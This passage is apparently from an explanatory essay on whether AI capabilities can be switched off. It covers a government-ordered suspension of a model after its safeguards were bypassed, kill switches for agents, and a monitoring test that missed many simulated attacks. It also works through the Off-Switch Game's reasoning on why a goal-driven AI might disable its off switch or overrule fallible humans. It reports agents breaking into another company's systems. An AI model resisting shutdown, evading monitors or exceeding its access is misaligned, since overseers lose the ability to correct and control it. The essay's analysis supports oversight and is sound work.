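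The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the method revealed no abilities unique to Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government's letter gave outsiders no details of its concern to weigh against it.

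When Fable 5 was suspended, open sessions ended with an error, and new ones used the customer's default model or the older Opus 4.8, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. Programs that called Fable 5 directly stopped getting answers. Subscribers were supposed to have the model at no extra cost until 22 June, but it was suspended for most of that period. Happy Mag's *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch* reports that those who had upgraded after 9 June could get a partial refund if they cancelled before 20 June.

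The model that returned was also more restricted. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests, which then went to Opus 4.8. One group of testers said Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, though IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* notes that nobody had independently verified this. Subscribers could use the model for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, which Anthropic extended to 12 July after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). After that they were due to pay for each use.

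The case shows that a provider can withdraw a hosted model within hours, even one it would rather keep running. If the government had sent the same order to a developer of open weights, it could have shut down its own service and asked hosting platforms to remove the files, but people who already had copies could have kept using them.

The switch was also crude. The order covered foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a customer's nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. A switch that can only cut off everyone disrupts more people each time it is used, so its holder will hesitate longer before using it again.

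Losing a model overnight also gives customers a reason to prefer one that nobody can take away. After the suspension, Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said that it had affected customers in both countries and raised the issue of technological sovereignty. Tse and colleagues likewise list less dependence on any single provider as an advantage of open weights. Safety researchers worry about models that cannot be recalled, but that is part of what some customers want.

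### Stopping an agent that is already running

Closing a customer's access is fairly simple when the model only answers questions. But an AI agent often has passwords and accounts on other systems, and may run on several machines at once. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that such a system has no single point where it can be shut off.

Developers are therefore building narrower switches. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells one that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue. This is much more precise than Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5, because a customer can stop one faulty agent and keep the others working.

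OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face. An AI system now monitors the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. They therefore pause when they are unsure, which is sensible if a mistaken pause does less harm than a missed attack. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

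Even a perfectly reliable off switch helps only if somebody notices the problem. In a test of Anthropic's monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, the system missed the same 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight of the others every time.

### When the switch works but nobody wants to use it

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, after the model had been available for over a year. Many users had grown attached to its manner and objected, and OpenAI brought it back the same month. OpenAI later retired the model, so the objections delayed its removal but did not prevent it.

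*Can't we just unplug it?*, a forum essay that grew out of a discussion with British foreign-policy officials, calls the difficulty of shutting a system down "un-unpluggability". It describes six properties that can cause it:

- **Rapidity:** the system becomes powerful before anyone can react.
- **Imperceptibility:** people don't notice its power or the harm it will do.
- **Robustness:** it has no single point of failure, so people have to find and disable many parts.
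- **Dependence:** other valuable things would suffer if it stopped.
- **Defence:** it can resist or deter an attempt to stop it, for example with cyberattacks, propaganda or legal protection.
- **Expansionism:** it copies itself or grows.

Published weights have something like the last property, even if the model does nothing on its own, because people copy them. GPT-4o is an example of a model that people came to depend on. According to the essay, the earliest difficulties with AI are likely to come from dependence, as much from emotional attachment as from economic need. It therefore warns against letting people come to see AI systems as friends or partners, however commercially attractive that may be.

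People who depend on a system for their livelihood or comfort would lose something if it were removed, so they have a reason to fight that. The essay asks who "we" are in "can't we just unplug it?" For a hosted model, "we" is most immediately the provider, but Fable 5 shows that a government can also switch a model off, and GPT-4o shows that customers can push to keep one available.

The obstacles to switching off a capability are therefore of different kinds, and a designer can do different things about each.

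| Obstacle | What it looks like | Can the provider still switch the capability off? | What would make it easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Copies of the weights are on other people's computers | No | Nothing reliable after release |
| Commercial | Customers leave, or their own products stop working | Yes, at a price | An alternative model that takes over |
| Contractual | The provider has promised access until a certain date | Yes, perhaps with refunds or damages | Terms that allow withdrawal for safety reasons |
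| Emotional | Users feel that they are losing a companion | Yes, against protests | Notice, and products that encourage less attachment |

The money or goodwill lost by switching a capability off can grow until it has the same effect as a technical obstacle. Suppose that leaving a harmful capability on for another year would do 12 units of damage, and that switching it off would do 1 unit for every month people have been using it, because they have built it into more and more of their work. After a year of use, the two are equal. From then on, anyone who looks only one year ahead will leave the capability on, even though it is as harmful as ever and the switch still works.

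A provider may reach that point much sooner. If it bears the whole cost of switching off but only a third of the damage, it will prefer to leave the capability on after four months of use. If damage is counted over five years, it comes to 60, and switching off remains worthwhile for society for longer, until people have used the capability for five years.

By this measure, Fable 5 was an easy case. Customers had used it for only three days and could fall back on Opus 4.8, so few can have come to depend on it. Its suspension shows that a provider can withdraw a model quickly, but is little evidence of whether a provider or government would be willing to do so after hospitals or schools had organised their work around it for three years. The earlier example from Acemoglu and Lensman, of schools that couldn't give up language models, is closer to that situation.

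### Why a machine might keep its off switch

In all these cases, people's copies, contracts and habits make the capability hard to switch off. An AI system could also have a reason to prevent a shutdown. A machine with a fixed goal usually makes less progress toward it when switched off, so disabling the switch would help it reach the goal, even if nobody has programmed it to value its own survival.

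Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, examine when a machine would have a reason to leave the switch alone. Their game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. It wants to do what is best for the human but doesn't know *U*, which may be positive or negative. The robot moves first and has three choices:

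1. It can act at once, bypassing the human.
2. It can tell the human what it plans to do and wait.
3. It can switch itself off.

If the robot waits, the human either switches it off or lets it go ahead. The table lists each outcome's value to the human, which the robot is trying to maximise.

| Robot's move | Human would switch it off | Human would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
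| Wait | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −30. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows the true value and chooses sensibly, waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average, because the human will stop the action if it is harmful. The robot therefore gains an average of 6 over acting at once by leaving the off switch working.

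Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. With a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative. The advantage of waiting is

Δ = E[value if the robot waits] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible. The proof rests on what the human's decision reveals. If the human presses the switch, the robot learns that the action was probably harmful. If a lightning strike were just as likely to turn off a helpful robot as a harmful one, being turned off would reveal nothing, and the robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to it.

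The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If it is 99% sure that the action is worth 10, acting at once is worth 9.6 and waiting is worth 9.9, a difference of 0.3. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting.

#### When the human makes mistakes

An AI has less reason to wait for a human's decision when the human is likely to make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car has good information about what it should do, and the toddler doesn't know when it should stop, so it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the child's reach.

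They model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. A simpler assumption, that the human makes the wrong choice with the same probability *e* in every case, is enough to show the effect. In the first example, waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 30 × *e* = 8 − 14*e*

The robot should wait as long as this is more than 2, which means the human can be wrong up to about 43% of the time. But if the robot is 99% sure of itself, it should wait only if the human is wrong less than about 3% of the time. A confident robot therefore has a reason to overrule people who are usually right, which would be dangerous if its confidence were misplaced.

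The game is a simplified model and doesn't show how current AI systems behave. It assumes that the designers have already built a robot that aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It also assumes that the robot truthfully announces its plan and that the human has time to respond.

### What designers lose by removing the switch themselves

If the designers remove the off switch, the robot can no longer choose to wait for a human who might stop it. It can only act at once or switch itself off, and the better of these is worth 2 in the first example instead of 8. The loss of 6 is the same as if the robot had disabled the switch itself. Making the robot uncertain about what people want no longer helps, however carefully the designers do it, because people can't respond by stopping it.

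Confident designers will underestimate this loss. If they believe a capability is 99% safe, the loss from removing the switch seems to be only 0.3. If the true figure is 80%, the loss is 6, or 20 times as much.

With one-way enablement, people have to approve a capability before they can know how it will change. A supporter could reply that they still have a say, because somebody must decide to enable the capability, just as the human in the game approves the robot's plan. That comparison is fair if the capability is used once, since the game ends after a single action. But an enabled capability may stay in use for years, during which the model, its users and the systems around it all change. If a capability is sound on the day somebody enables it and has a 10% chance of becoming harmful in each following year, there is a 41% chance that it will become harmful within five years.

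The case for removing the switch is stronger when the people who hold it are likely to misuse it. An intruder might shut down a system that a hospital needs, or an official might order a shutdown on thin evidence. In the example, removing the switch is better if its holders are wrong more than 43% of the time. But that calculation assumes that a mistaken shutdown is permanent and people lose the entire benefit. Shutdowns can be temporary. Anthropic's customers, for example, got Fable 5 back after 19 days. If a mistaken shutdown is soon corrected and people lose only a tenth of the benefit, waiting is worth 8 − 6.8*e*, and the switch is worth keeping unless its holders are wrong more than 88% of the time.

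People who are wrong that often shouldn't control the switch, but designers can give it to somebody else. The car in the example doesn't need a button that the toddler can reach, and its designers could still let a parent or a remote operator stop it.
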